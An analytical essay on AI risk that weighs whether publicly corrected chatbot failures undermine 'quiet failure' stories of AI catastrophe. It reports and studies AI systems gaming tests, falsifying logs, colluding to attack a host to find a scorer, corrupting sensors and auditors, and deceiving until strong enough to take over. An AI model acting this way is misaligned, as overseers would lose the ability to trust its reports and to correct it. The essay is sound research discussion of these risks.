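# Whether visible, quickly corrected language-model failures count against quiet AI failure stories

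## The quiet failure stories and the objection to them

A quiet failure story describes an AI catastrophe in which the decisive failures go unnoticed, or nobody can show that they are failures, until they can't be corrected. Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems try to do what people want), wrote two of the best-known examples, *What failure looks like* (2019) and *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). Andrew Critch, a mathematician who also works on AI risk, wrote a third, the "production web", in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).

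All three predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Since then many people have used language models, and many of the failures they met were easy to see. Chatbots invented court cases and insulted their users. People posted the evidence, journalists wrote about it, and the developer changed the model, often within days. This record may count against the stories, but it may also be what we should expect early on if the stories are right, while people can still see and repair what goes wrong.

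Here, a visible failure is unwanted model behaviour that people outside the developer can recognise as a failure when they encounter it. A correction is a change that stops a failure, such as withdrawing an update, adding a filter or retraining the model. A correction can stop a failure without removing its cause, and much of the dispute is about how often that happens.

### How developers train a language model

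A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of writing and, at each point, adjust the parameters to make the word that came next more probable. The resulting model can imitate almost any kind of writing but has no particular tendency to be useful. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, something scores them, and the training software shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. *Success without dignity*, an essay on how the world might avoid an AI catastrophe, describes the same two stages, with humans judging the answers in the second.

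People cannot score every answer, so they score a sample, and developers train a second model to predict the scores. The second model then scores most of the answers. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The scores are a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers train a system on in place of what people want. A rater reading tax advice can't see whether it would hold up in an audit, and if she knows no tax law, she will tend to prefer the answer that sounds expert. Suppose the score *s* of an answer equals its real worth *v* plus an error *e*, the amount by which raters overrate or underrate it. Any method that selects for high *s* also selects for high *e*, and where *v* has little room left to improve, nearly all further gains in *s* come from *e*. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or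 their interests, is a common example, because people like agreement and score it well.

Developers also reward results that software can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. That proxy fails through reward hacking, in which the model scores well without doing the intended task, for instance by altering the tests.

Christiano worried early about how large the error could become. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, quotes him in the comments below the 2019 post as "quite confident" that a world that looks appealing on screen differs from a good one. Christiano thought this gap was already large and expected it to widen. *Success without dignity* also ties the danger to the size of the gap: the more a system can raise its score by deceiving, manipulating or overpowering its supervisors, the worse the outlook.

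### The plots

Christiano opens the 2019 post by setting aside the popular picture of a malicious system that surprises its makers and seizes power. Part I, "going out with a whimper", describes a failure in which no system seizes power. Machine learning makes it far easier to reach goals that people can measure over short periods, but helps much less with goals they can't measure. For example, it helps more with persuading a person than with helping that person find out what is true, and more with reducing reported crimes than with preventing crime. Companies, police forces and legislatures use it to pursue the measurable goals. For a while, improving the measures also advances the underlying goals, and people fix a measure when it stops tracking its goal. Later, the measures improve without advancing the goals. The police lower the number of complaints by suppressing them. Investors own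 shares in increasingly profitable corporations, while advisers manipulate them into believing that their money affects the world.

In Part I, people lose the ability to tell whether things are going well at all, though no single event is hidden from them. Owners and officials lose it too, because the machines have learned to improve the figures they would check. Christiano expects real disagreement among educated people about whether anything is wrong, because most people are getting richer and the change looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. In the comments he adds that videos of the world would still look acceptable to a human judge at that point, and that understanding the deep problem would require facts beyond human comprehension. Attempts to fix the problem fail partly because the work has become too complicated for unaided people, so it too proceeds by trial and error against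 some easy measure. A state that slows down on its own falls behind economically and militarily.

Part II, "going out with a bang", adds a different mechanism. Training tries out vast numbers of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. Some of these might seek influence for its own sake, and such a system would also score well, since a good score is a route to influence. Developers therefore cannot use the score to tell it apart from a system that simply does its job. Christiano does not know how common such systems would be, but he finds it very plausible that they would arise by default. In this story the system's aim is hidden, and even developers, who are best placed to find it, cannot. If they give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for getting it.

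In Part II, the failure builds quietly but ends visibly. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures among automated systems that everyone depends on, and influence-seeking systems stop cooperating because cooperation no longer benefits them. Christiano also describes a version without open destruction, in which military leaders issue an order one day and nothing happens.

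In the second Christiano story, from 2021, society is more competent and the result worse than he expected. Machines run factories, investments and weapons procurement, and people judge them by results because they can no longer follow the reasoning. People fix the early failures and add sensors, auditors, and auditors of the auditors, each of which makes it harder for a system to look good while doing harm. But machines increasingly build the sensors and do the auditing too, and training has pushed all of them towards producing no reports of trouble. Eventually the machines break or take over the sensors, and the records continue to show that all is well.

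Long before the end, investigators who take a suspicious factory apart find machinery whose purpose they cannot work out. Some AI auditors find no problem, while others, trained to be sceptical, always report one but cannot demonstrate it in terms a person would understand, so a warning can be true and public but still useless. People could still have shut everything down at an earlier stage, but anyone who did so alone would have had to accept military irrelevance. In a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that once people have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion artificial employees, almost everyone doing anything will oppose rolling the change back, and "everyone" will no longer mean humans.

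Critch's production web story begins with ordinary office software. Management tools become good enough to run companies, competition forces firms to adopt them, and the most automated firms start trading mainly with each other. These firms nominally aim at production, but their real objectives are encoded in large, opaque sets of parameters left over from early training. In one version, the companies stop using ordinary currency, so audits reveal little. Even their own boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or appeasing them. Courts don't help either, because American antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting cheap goods.

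Unlike the people in Christiano's second story, the humans in Critch's story realise "with collective certainty" that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, but by then the facilities are too widespread, too well defended and too bound up with basic needs to stop. In another version, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the strict ones give way. Shutting the system down would then mean civil war. Critch's larger claim is that the process survives the removal of any participant, because if one company behaves well or closes, another takes over its role. Most corrections of language models since 2022 have each changed a single company's product.

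### The objection

Set out as an argument, the case against these stories runs as follows.

1. Since late 2022 people have noticed failures of language models and publicised them, and developers have reversed many of them quickly, as when OpenAI withdrew a flattering update of its model GPT-4o in April 2025.
2. Developers have commercial reasons to fix failures, because failures cost them customers and attract regulators.
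3. Both conditions will last. As systems grow more capable, people will still notice the failures that matter, and developers will still be willing and able to fix them.
4. So developers will go on fixing failures before any of them becomes irreversible.

The conclusion depends on Premise 3, which is a forecast. Corrected chatbot failures, however many, are a guide to failures in an automated arms industry only if the two kinds of failure are similar.

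Shulman made a related argument in 2019, before there was any such record. He doubted in the comments that the world could stay in the situation in Part I for long. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and would largely reverse harms such as Facebook's maximisation of clicks. If they had lost the power to do this, the slide would continue to near-total loss of control. On this view, early corrections are important evidence of whether people can still reverse such harms.

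OpenAI has built a policy on something close to premise 3. Its *How we think about safety and alignment*, published around March 2025, contrasts two views of how AI progresses. If powerful AI arrives in one jump, developers can only rehearse for it, and they should treat today's systems with more caution than those systems seem to need. OpenAI took that approach in 2019 when it initially withheld GPT-2. If progress is continuous, developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. In the resulting practice, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the company releases gradually more powerful systems, watches what goes wrong and applies the lessons to the next one.

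In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that limited internal use of a model for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure. It paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. This supports the claim that use finds failures that tests miss, but it also means that OpenAI's pre-release tests had let these failures through.

OpenAI's statement is more careful than the objection. The company warns against assuming "alignment by default" and calls lessons from earlier models useful "but not definitive" for later ones. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, who once led OpenAI's policy research, still thought the statement shifted the burden of proof too far, favouring release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. In a quiet failure story, such evidence arrives too late or never. The Machine Intelligence Research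 Institute has long warned of extinction from AI. Its *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, uncertainty is a reason to wait.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base the case more on institutions than on any one developer's policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that no organisation hands a consequential decision to a system that has not first proved reliable in smaller matters. Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips from the shop as fast as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals, its owners shut it down and redesign it, so a robot with that flaw is never given important work. They treat deception as an engineering problem, arguing that defenders can look inside the system they are testing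 and that progress in AI improves detection along with deception.

Narayanan and Kapoor support the commercial premise with the example of self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and came to lead the field. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and headed for closure, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. They think poor safety was part of the cause. They also give social media recommendation algorithms as a counterexample. These may have done widespread harm, yet market pressure did not correct them and regulators were slow to act. A crash can be traced to the car, whereas researchers still dispute how news feeds have affected people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. This is a large concession, because Part I of Christiano's 2019 post is about harms of the second kind.

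The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, argues that adopters are less careful than the objection assumes. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites the day xAI's chatbot Grok declared itself "MechaHitler". xAI briefly took it down and then redeployed it, and millions of people went on asking it for facts. Supporters of the objection see a visible failure that was quickly corrected. The AI Futures Project concludes instead that the boldest adopters set the pace of adoption and that a scandal barely slows them. It accepts that controls around a system are valuable while AI is near human level, but doubts that they will keep working once AI surpasses that level. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the premise, since they do not expect such systems.

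### Aeroplanes and demons

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker states the objection most plainly in *AI Alignment is the Default* (2026). He was responding to AI 2040, a proposal to pause development once systems are highly capable and use them for alignment research before going further. Decker compares alignment to aviation safety, which has no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. When an engine fails from metal fatigue, regulators require inspections, and that cause of crashes goes away. Engineers also test in advance, build in redundancy and monitor for deviations, so they do not need to wait for a crash. Nobody works on keeping flying saucers in the air, but if someone invents one, he argues, the same methods will apply. Decker expects alignment by default because he thinks training a model not to kill people is the same kind of task as training it to write working code.

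*Alignment will happen by default*, an essay with the same thesis, cites as evidence that reinforcement learning has led to less reward hacking than the author expected, and that each release seems to reduce it further. But observed hacking could fall either because models hack less or because people catch less of it.

Scott Alexander replied to Decker on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, asking whether the method would work on Decker himself. In his scenario, strong but very slow demons enslave Decker in Hell and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, until he does neither. They now plan to clone him a million times and give the clones superhuman strength. When Decker asks how they will control this army, each demon gives a version of Decker's own argument, that beatings have solved every problem so far and new problems will get new beatings. When Decker objects that slaves may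 obey while they are weak and revolt once they are strong, the wisest demon hits him for saying so and considers the objection dealt with.

In the parable, a penalty might remove a wish, or it might teach the owner of the wish when to act on it. Alexander gives the example of a child whose parents punish him for stealing biscuits. The child may come to respect property, or he may learn not to get caught, and good behaviour in front of his parents is consistent with either. A commenter on Decker's post makes the same point about models, arguing that developers cannot tell from training whether they have changed a system's goals or taught it what they expect to see.

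Alexander argues that AI systems are less like aeroplanes than Decker thinks, citing a July 2026 incident described in a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI was running many copies of its models on a hacking test, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them set up a shared message board and cooperated to cheat. Some falsified the records of their own actions. Several hundred joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the test's scoring program. OpenAI had noticed odd traffic in June and blocked it without working out what it was, but the agents later found a better channel. At least one of the models had gone through ordinary alignment training.

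The incident weakens the comparison with aviation because the agents chose their actions partly by predicting what the scorer would check, whereas inspecting metal does not change where it fatigues. Their behaviour still fell well short of the demons', since they pursued a score, showed no sign of seeking freedom and, as Alexander himself notes, took few steps to hide from humans. He also grants in a footnote that misbehaviour learned in this kind of training may not spread readily to other settings, which makes the case slightly weaker evidence. As another of Decker's commenters points out, both sides expect future AI to behave much like present AI, only smarter, and their main disagreement is whether present AI is aligned.

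### Three claims that the objection can attack

The stories combine claims that a visible, corrected failure affects to very different degrees.

One claim is that failures are hidden from the start. Neither Christiano nor Critch says this about failures in general, and the record since 2022 refutes that general claim. Part II of the 2019 post comes closest, describing systems that look innocuous from early on while they gather influence. A chatbot that insults people is weak evidence about whether another system is behaving well for strategic reasons. Christiano does give a possible reason for reassurance, which is that training changes systems gradually, so they might settle into doing roughly the right thing before they are sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

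Another is that failures become hidden later, as systems outgrow the people and instruments that check them. Part I and the 2021 story both depend on this claim. A count of repaired failures is relevant to it only through premise 3. It would be better to measure the time between the start of a failure and its discovery by someone able to correct it, and to track whether this detection lag grows or shrinks as models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI strengthens detection as fast as it strengthens deception is the direct reply, and evidence could in principle settle whether they are right.

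The last is that correction eventually stops working, even where everyone can see the failure. The ending of the production web story depends on this claim, and publicity about failures is not evidence against it. Withdrawing a chatbot update does little harm to a developer's business and gives users back a version they already had, so it is poor evidence that companies or governments would stop something they depended on. The closures in the self-driving industry are better evidence, because Cruise and Uber lost whole lines of business. But they were also easy cases, because a car crash leaves little doubt about which product failed, and cities could manage without the service.

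## What the stories predicted about early failures

Supporters of the quiet failure stories can reply that the stories lead us to expect visible, repairable failures at first. This reply would be weak if somebody had thought of it only after the failures appeared. The stories and many of the comments on them predate ChatGPT, so we can check what people then expected of an early legible phase, when people can still see, understand and fix failures.

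### Christiano's forecasts from 2019 to 2021

Both parts of *What failure looks like* include a phase of early failures. In Part I, people can still repair bad proxies during this phase, which Christiano expects to last "for a while". The early failures in Part II are more dramatic. An automated corporation may take the money and run, or an automated police force may start seizing resources and resist being shut down.

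Christiano thinks people in Part II will broadly understand the danger but struggle to say how large it is, and that the remedy may be expensive. They may therefore wait for a clear warning shot, a limited failure that leads people to act against a larger danger of the same kind. But if they do well at "nipping small failures in the bud", there may be no medium-sized warning shots at all. On this view, quickly repairing small failures prevents some harm, but also the events that might have persuaded people to adopt a deeper solution. The claim is hard to test because a world with no serious problem would also have few medium-sized failures.

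In the comments, Christiano told Shulman in 2019 that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Even if they failed, he thought they would most likely avoid the most overt failures, such as AI systems tampering with sensors or killing people, for a long time. He reasoned that a system on its way to corrupting a sensor would usually pass through intermediate stages, where a weaker AI could recognise the hints and training would penalise them. He expected this protection to break down eventually, but quite late.

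The most specific forecast is in a reply to *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, which Daniel Kokotajlo posted on the AI Alignment Forum in March 2020. The forecast is that AI employees will embezzle funds, AI soldiers will desert, "AI assistants will threaten and manipulate their users", and systems will cover up their failures. Christiano probably wrote the reply, since it uses his term "intent alignment" and makes an argument that he repeated under his own name in 2023. In his response to it, Kokotajlo treated whether COVID-19 would kill millions as an open question, so the reply dates from early in the pandemic.

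According to the reply, such failures would be rare, with periodic high-profile blow-ups, and plenty of people would work on the problem because they wanted AI to be useful. They would gradually stamp out failures until only the "patient+treacherous" ones were left, those of systems that behave well until they can safely stop. The earlier incidents would serve as a warning only to the extent that people were willing to generalise from them.

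In Christiano's 2021 story, the early failures are frauds. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which regulators shut down after people with bad AI advice lose a lot of money. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist. In a war game, one side's drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the communications and make everything look fine.

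Christiano calls these problems easy to fix. In his story, developers penalise an adviser when a fraud is discovered later, correct the audited figures and train on the corrected ones, and check the city by satellite. The models learn that their goal includes making sure nothing looks suspicious next year. Soon nobody deploys a carelessly trained system, because everyone knows it would immediately betray its owner. A threatened wave of drone crime leads to rules that make attacks traceable. People can see that they are safe, but they don't understand how the rules work. The early phase gradually gives way to the later one, as each repair succeeds and makes the whole system harder to understand.

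Christiano doubted that society would be so competent. He described other stories in which AI systems defraud and steal from people "all over the place" much earlier, and the mechanisms for correcting them collapse. Failures would be visible in those stories too.

### Accounts that expected little warning

The best-known argument that AI could give no warning is the "treacherous turn", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014). A weak AI with aims its makers would reject has reason to cooperate, because they would otherwise shut it down or change it. Once it is strong enough to win, it stops cooperating. Its good behaviour while weak is therefore poor evidence of what it will do later. Kokotajlo noted in the comments on *What failure looks like* that Part II follows much the same sequence, except that its systems game their tests, while Bostrom's AI prepares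 in secret. Another commenter, Zack Davis, described Part II as a treacherous turn that happens bit by bit, in many systems across society.

Bostrom did expect some early failures, though. In one of his scenarios, a driverless lorry crashes and a military drone fires on civilians. People correct these failures, and engineers find that smarter systems make fewer such mistakes. The industry concludes that smarter AI is safer, which holds only until the systems are smart enough to deceive.

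Kokotajlo opened the 2020 thread because he doubted that warning shots were plausible. He asked for events that would change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who dismissed existential risk from AI. He thought the range of ability between an AI too stupid to scare anyone and one too smart to fail at taking over was narrow. A system inside that range would probably know that it might fail, and wait. The most likely exception he saw was a system with little to gain from waiting, which might gamble on a 1% chance of success. He gave something like this about a 5% probability.

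The person who replied, probably Christiano, asked whether the narrow range existed for people, since plenty of people can kill or frighten others without being able to take over a country. Kokotajlo answered that almost nobody can come close to taking over the world, and that the disagreement was over the bar. He also conceded that a series of minor events might gradually convince most sceptics, and called this much more likely than a single shock. He doubted that there would be decisive warnings but did not dispute the prediction of many small failures.

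Few events would meet his standard. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study which found that sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25% after a series of AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. The case for a narrow range also looks weaker than it did in 2020. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that AI abilities have turned out to be jagged, so a model that is excellent at some tasks may overestimate its ability at others and fail in public.

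In a 2020 exchange with fellow alignment researcher Rohin Shah and others, Evan Hubinger gave a different reason to expect no early warning of deception. He expected advanced AI systems to be homogeneous, meaning similarly aligned, because organisations would copy one another's methods or adapt the same trained model to many tasks. If the first advanced system was deceptive and its developers missed this in training, its successors would probably have similar goals. They could coordinate, wait for the best moment and defect together, and people could not recover. Hubinger defined a warning shot for a problem as obvious real-world harm that a deployed model causes because of that problem, and he expected none for deception by default.

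Shah replied that this would require a sudden jump in what AI systems could jointly do. Without a jump, he thought people could discover the deception in several ways. A system might be too incompetent to hide it, or get caught trying a deceptive plan. It might act early because its developers were about to replace it, or a researcher or another AI might expose it. He pointed out that people are also very alike, and they catch one another in lies without anyone first trying to take over the world.

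A third participant answered that no jump was needed. Suppose an AI becomes good at deception, and at judging whether a takeover would succeed, before it can carry one out. Then it will not try until it can win, even if all three abilities grow smoothly. Mutinous sailors likewise keep quiet until there are enough of them. Shah agreed about attempts to take over the world but thought the argument had little bearing on smaller deceptions, such as an AI tricking a chief executive into handing over the company's money.

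Shah then estimated the probability that a warning shot of each size would happen by the time AI systems capable of deliberately causing that much harm were doing a significant amount of work. He assumed that there would be no sudden jump in ability and that nobody would yet have solved the problem in practice.

- He gave 95% to minor incidents with some real damage, such as an assistant that falsely says it cannot use a scheduling tool because it prefers email.
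- He gave 90% to incidents comparable to crimes, such as an AI that embezzles from the company it runs.
- He gave 60% to major incidents, such as an AI that blows up an "enemy building" after hiding the plan from its own designers.
- He gave 20% to a failed attempt to take over the world.

Nobody in these debates predicted that early AI would fail invisibly. Hubinger came closest, but his forecast covered only models that could deceive well enough to get through training. He assumed that developers would catch models that were worse at deception and not deploy them.

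### Critics who expected repairs to work

Many people who doubted the stories also expected visible failures. Shulman argued that people would reverse early harms, which they could do only if they noticed them. Shah wrote in the same comments that he "somewhat" expected even Part I to be solved by default, because people could use AI to strengthen their own reasoning. Shah's Alignment Newsletter issue *AN #80* summarises conversations with four researchers, including Shah, who thought that AI safety would be solved by default and that sudden jumps were relatively unlikely.

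Donald Hobson, another commenter on *What failure looks like*, described how patching would work. He imagined systems a little better than those of 2019, which learn by trial and error and which people trust with real jobs. If such a system ran a city's traffic lights and nobody had told it that crashes are bad, it would have to cause several crashes, and probably several public outcries, before it learned otherwise. A system told to reduce crime might lengthen the form for reporting one. People would soon notice this and patch the system, and this would happen many times before it found a trick they missed.

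Hobson thought people would miss few harmful tricks, so any remaining mismatch of goals would be "moderately minor" and AI would be no worse aligned than modern capitalism. He limited this argument to AI that learns by trial and error, and he expected a superintelligence, if anyone built one, to make the argument irrelevant.

However, one detail of Hobson's example supports Christiano. The traffic system learns to cause only crashes "that can be blamed on someone else", rather than to avoid crashes altogether. Hobson and Christiano therefore agree that correcting a system can teach it to conceal harm, but they disagree about how much harm it could then conceal.

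In the same comments, John Maxwell raised an objection similar to the one people now base on chatbot failures. He pointed to a boat-racing program that went round collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race. He asked why the boat did not race properly to fool its makers, if scoring well in training is the best way to gain influence. One answer is that the program did not know it had makers, but Maxwell argued that knowing this would not change its behaviour.

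Christiano replied that he was mostly worried about the mechanism in Part II, in which training happens to select a system that seeks influence for its own sake. On this account, a boat that misbehaves openly is evidence only about systems too simple to pursue a high score as a step in a longer plan. The same reply applies to many chatbot failures, but it becomes less convincing if models that clearly can plan keep failing openly.

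### A story that needs no malfunction

Jan Kulveit also commented on *What failure looks like*, offering "reasons for some careful optimism". He later led a paper, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which describes how catastrophe could happen even if every AI system worked properly and did what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so even people with little formal power have something to withhold. If AI can do this work more cheaply, that dependence weakens. People may keep the vote even as governments need them less, and companies that gain from automation can spend the proceeds on shaping the law.

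Visible failures of language models barely test this account, because they are departures from what developers wanted. A customer-service model that never lies or insults anyone will probably replace more workers than a faulty one, so correcting the faults might even speed up the process. Better tests would be labour's share of income, or how responsive governments are to voters whose taxes they no longer need. The record of corrections still matters indirectly, because institutions that respond well to one kind of harm may also respond to another.

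Part I of Christiano's 2019 post raises a similar difficulty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked in the comments whether it described the future, since existing systems were already making it harder for society to pursue anything it could not measure quickly. If he was right, the process Part I describes was under way before anyone used a chatbot, and the date of the first chatbot scandal is little evidence of how far that process has gone.

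### The forecasts and the record

The table compares each account's forecast for the early period with what has happened since. Some of the forecasts concern systems much more capable than a chatbot.

| Account | Forecast for the early period | Observation | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like* | People recognise problems and improve proxies for a while; some systems fail catastrophically | Developers reversed many chatbot failures quickly | Good on repair; the failures were mostly milder than his examples |
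| 2020 reply, probably Christiano's | Assistants threaten users; people stamp out overt failures; patient systems remain | Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023 | Good on threats; the last step is untested |
| Christiano's 2021 story | Fraud and faked reports, each easy to fix | AI agents falsified records of their actions in OpenAI's July 2026 hacking test | Partial; this happened in a test, outside the automated economy of the story |
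| Bostrom | Mishaps that smarter systems avoid, then betrayal without warning | Many mishaps | Good on mishaps; betrayal is untested |
| Kokotajlo | Small failures, but probably no failed takeover that shocks sceptics | Many small failures | Good, though most other accounts agree |
| Hubinger | No warning shot for deception; similar systems defect together or not at all | In July 2026 about 1,200 agents shared a message board and several hundred joined an attack | Mixed; they coordinated, but only some attacked, and their aim was a test score |
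| Shah | Warning shots of increasing size, each less likely than the last | The July 2026 attack would have been a crime if people had carried it out | Good up to roughly his 90% level |
| Shulman and Hobson | People notice failures and fix them | Many quick corrections | Good so far |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | People lose influence even where systems work as intended | Malfunctions and repairs | Barely tested |

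Most of the accounts, including those that predict different endings, fit the early record about equally well. They differ on what happens after people correct the easy failures, and on whether more capable systems will keep failing where people can see.

### What the authors have said since 2022

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk published in February 2023, Christiano explained how correction might make matters worse. He said a system could cheat for a high score by flattering its human judges, writing code that breaks the tests they run, falsifying logs to hide errors, or compromising the server that people would use to investigate. In the most extreme case, AI systems acting together could disempower people so that nobody could ever go back and lower the score.

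From the system's point of view, anything short of the last step is a mistake if people later discover it and penalise it. Christiano therefore did not expect AI to move steadily along the range. He thought systems would make some of the smaller mistakes, learn that people respond by checking harder, and reach "this fork in the road", where, like the child in Alexander's example, they may learn either to behave well or not to get caught. He said it was unclear which they would learn, and he put the probability of the outcomes he was describing in the tens of per cent, well short of very likely. He also warned that developers who train against every local failure risk "overfitting to the problems you're able to correct". A system may learn that if it misbehaves at all, it should do so on a much bigger scale.

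In the talk, Christiano also said that if these problems were real, he expected clear experimental evidence and some failures outside the laboratory to appear in advance. He did not think people would give up on language models if a chatbot threatened to kill a user's family over a bad rating. Bing Chat had already threatened users by then, so he was predicting only how people would react to such a threat.

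Other writers were more cautious about Bing Chat. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Karnofsky asked whether its threats were the first signs of the dangers he had been writing about, and answered "yes and no". Hubinger compiled examples of its behaviour in *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, and thezvi called the collection excellent in *AI #1*. These examples do not contradict Hubinger's 2020 forecast, because a chatbot that openly threatens people is not hiding its behaviour.

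The title of So8res (2022), *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, states the prediction that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made less than two months before ChatGPT's release. In If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?*, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, his co-author on a later book, have since described the reaction to existing warning signs as closer to "no response" than to a bad one. They are assessing their own forecast, and they do not claim that an AI has yet given a large, unambiguous warning.

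Some failures were cruder than Christiano's earlier comments suggested. In 2019 he expected weaker AI systems to recognise hints of tampering, so that training would penalise it. A LessWrong commenter later asked how this fitted with OpenAI's o3 lying blatantly, or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 rewriting the code that tested its work. Either the companies were not using AI judges to catch such behaviour, or the judges were not working well. Christiano's prediction was slightly wrong here, but this does not much help the objection either, since it means developers were worse at catching obvious failures than he had assumed.

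### Is the early phase an afterthought?

The dates rule out the simplest version of the charge. Christiano wrote about a period of successful repair in 2019, and the forecast of threatening assistants followed in 2020. In 2022, before ChatGPT, Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* also described a scenario where AI companies work hard on everyday safety but take only basic precautions against takeover. She offered it as a starting point for discussion, without claiming to believe it.

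Christiano can fairly be credited with predicting threats and fraud by AI systems, but crediting him with predicting everything that has gone wrong since would involve some hindsight. The early failures in his stories involve fraud, theft, threats or concealment. A chatbot that invents a court case because it cannot distinguish a real citation from a plausible one is making a different kind of error, and his stories don't depend on such errors. He also didn't say that the early phase would consist mainly of embarrassing conversations.

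A more serious weakness is that the early phase has no fixed length. About a year after *What failure looks like* was published, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, complained that its account of cascading failures did not constrain his expectations about what the systems would be doing, and he came to think the scenario less likely. The same complaint applies to the early phase. Christiano's 2021 story could take anywhere from three to thirty years, depending partly on when one starts counting, and he also sketched an alternative in which correction fails almost at once. A defender who accepts both versions can explain quick repairs, failed repairs and a long wait.

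The texts suggest some signs that the phase is ending. People would no longer be able to judge AI decisions except by their results, and machines would take over finding and fixing failures. A commenter on the 2019 post, niplav, proposed studying how the frequency of premature treacherous turns changes as AI becomes more intelligent. If clumsy attempts continue at every level of ability, Hubinger's forecast and Kokotajlo's narrow range both look less plausible. If they stop, the systems may have become safe or may be waiting for a better opportunity, and a count of public failures cannot distinguish the two. Christiano's 2023 forecast is easier to refute, because he expected laboratory evidence before any catastrophe. If researchers looked hard for systems that respond to correction by hiding misbehaviour and kept finding none, that would count against his forecast.

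## How much a corrected failure should change the odds

Most of the accounts in the previous section led people to expect visible failures early on, whatever ending they predict, so a record of such failures can do little to show which account is right. We can calculate how much it should change the odds with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

### Bayes' rule

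The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. When evidence arrives, we multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if true) ÷ P(evidence if false)

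The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. Suppose a reader gives a 20% probability to a quiet failure story that includes an early legible phase. She thinks a record like the one since 2022, full of visible failures and quick corrections, had a probability of 0.8 if the story is true. She puts it at 0.95 if the story is false, because a world in which correction works would almost certainly produce such a record. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84, so her odds fall from 0.25 to about 0.21, and her probability falls from 20% to about 17%.

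Suppose instead that she had given the same 20% to a story in which failures are hidden from the start. If that story were true, the probability of the record would be perhaps 0.1. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.105, and her probability falls to about 2.6%. In practice, people give some probability to several stories at once. If she had given 5% to the story of hidden failures and 15% to the one with an early phase, her total after seeing the record would be about 14%, nearly all of it for the story with an early phase.

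The two sides can dispute these probabilities. Someone who thinks the record counts against the stories might give it a probability of only 0.4 if the stories are true, which lowers 20% to just under 10%. A supporter of Christiano's 2021 story might reverse the original figures, to 0.95 if the story is true and 0.8 if it is false, because successful repairs are part of how people in that story get into trouble. That raises 20% to 23%.

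Ten similar corrections should change the odds about as much as one. We can multiply the ratios for separate corrections only if the corrections are independent once we assume that the story is true, or that it is false, and these are not. Suppose the ratio of 0.84 reflects a 16% chance that, if the story is true, the early phase would already be over. If the phase is still going on, developers will correct nearly every failure, just as they would if the story were false. The total ratio is then about 0.84 after ten corrections or a hundred. Applying 0.84 once for every correction would wrongly reduce a probability of 20% to about 4% after ten corrections, and to almost nothing after a hundred. Later corrections add something only if they differ from the earlier ones in a way that matters, for instance because the model is much more capable or nobody was supervising it.

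### Failures that nobody found

The calculation also assumes that we know which kinds of failure the record covers. Any list of known failures contains only those that someone could detect. We call this bias selection by detectability.

Suppose people find 90% of overt failures and 10% of subtle ones, and a list of known failures contains 90 overt ones and 10 subtle ones. We can estimate how many failures of each kind occurred by dividing the number found by the share that people find. That gives 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 overt failures and 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 subtle ones, so the two kinds were equally common, even though the list makes it look as if models mostly fail in obvious ways.

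The estimate for subtle failures depends heavily on the detection rate, which people rarely know. If they find ten subtle failures in a year, the total was 200 at a detection rate of 5% and 1,000 at a rate of 1%. An unknown detection rate also makes trends hard to judge, because if subtle failures doubled in number while the chance of finding each one halved, people would still find ten a year.

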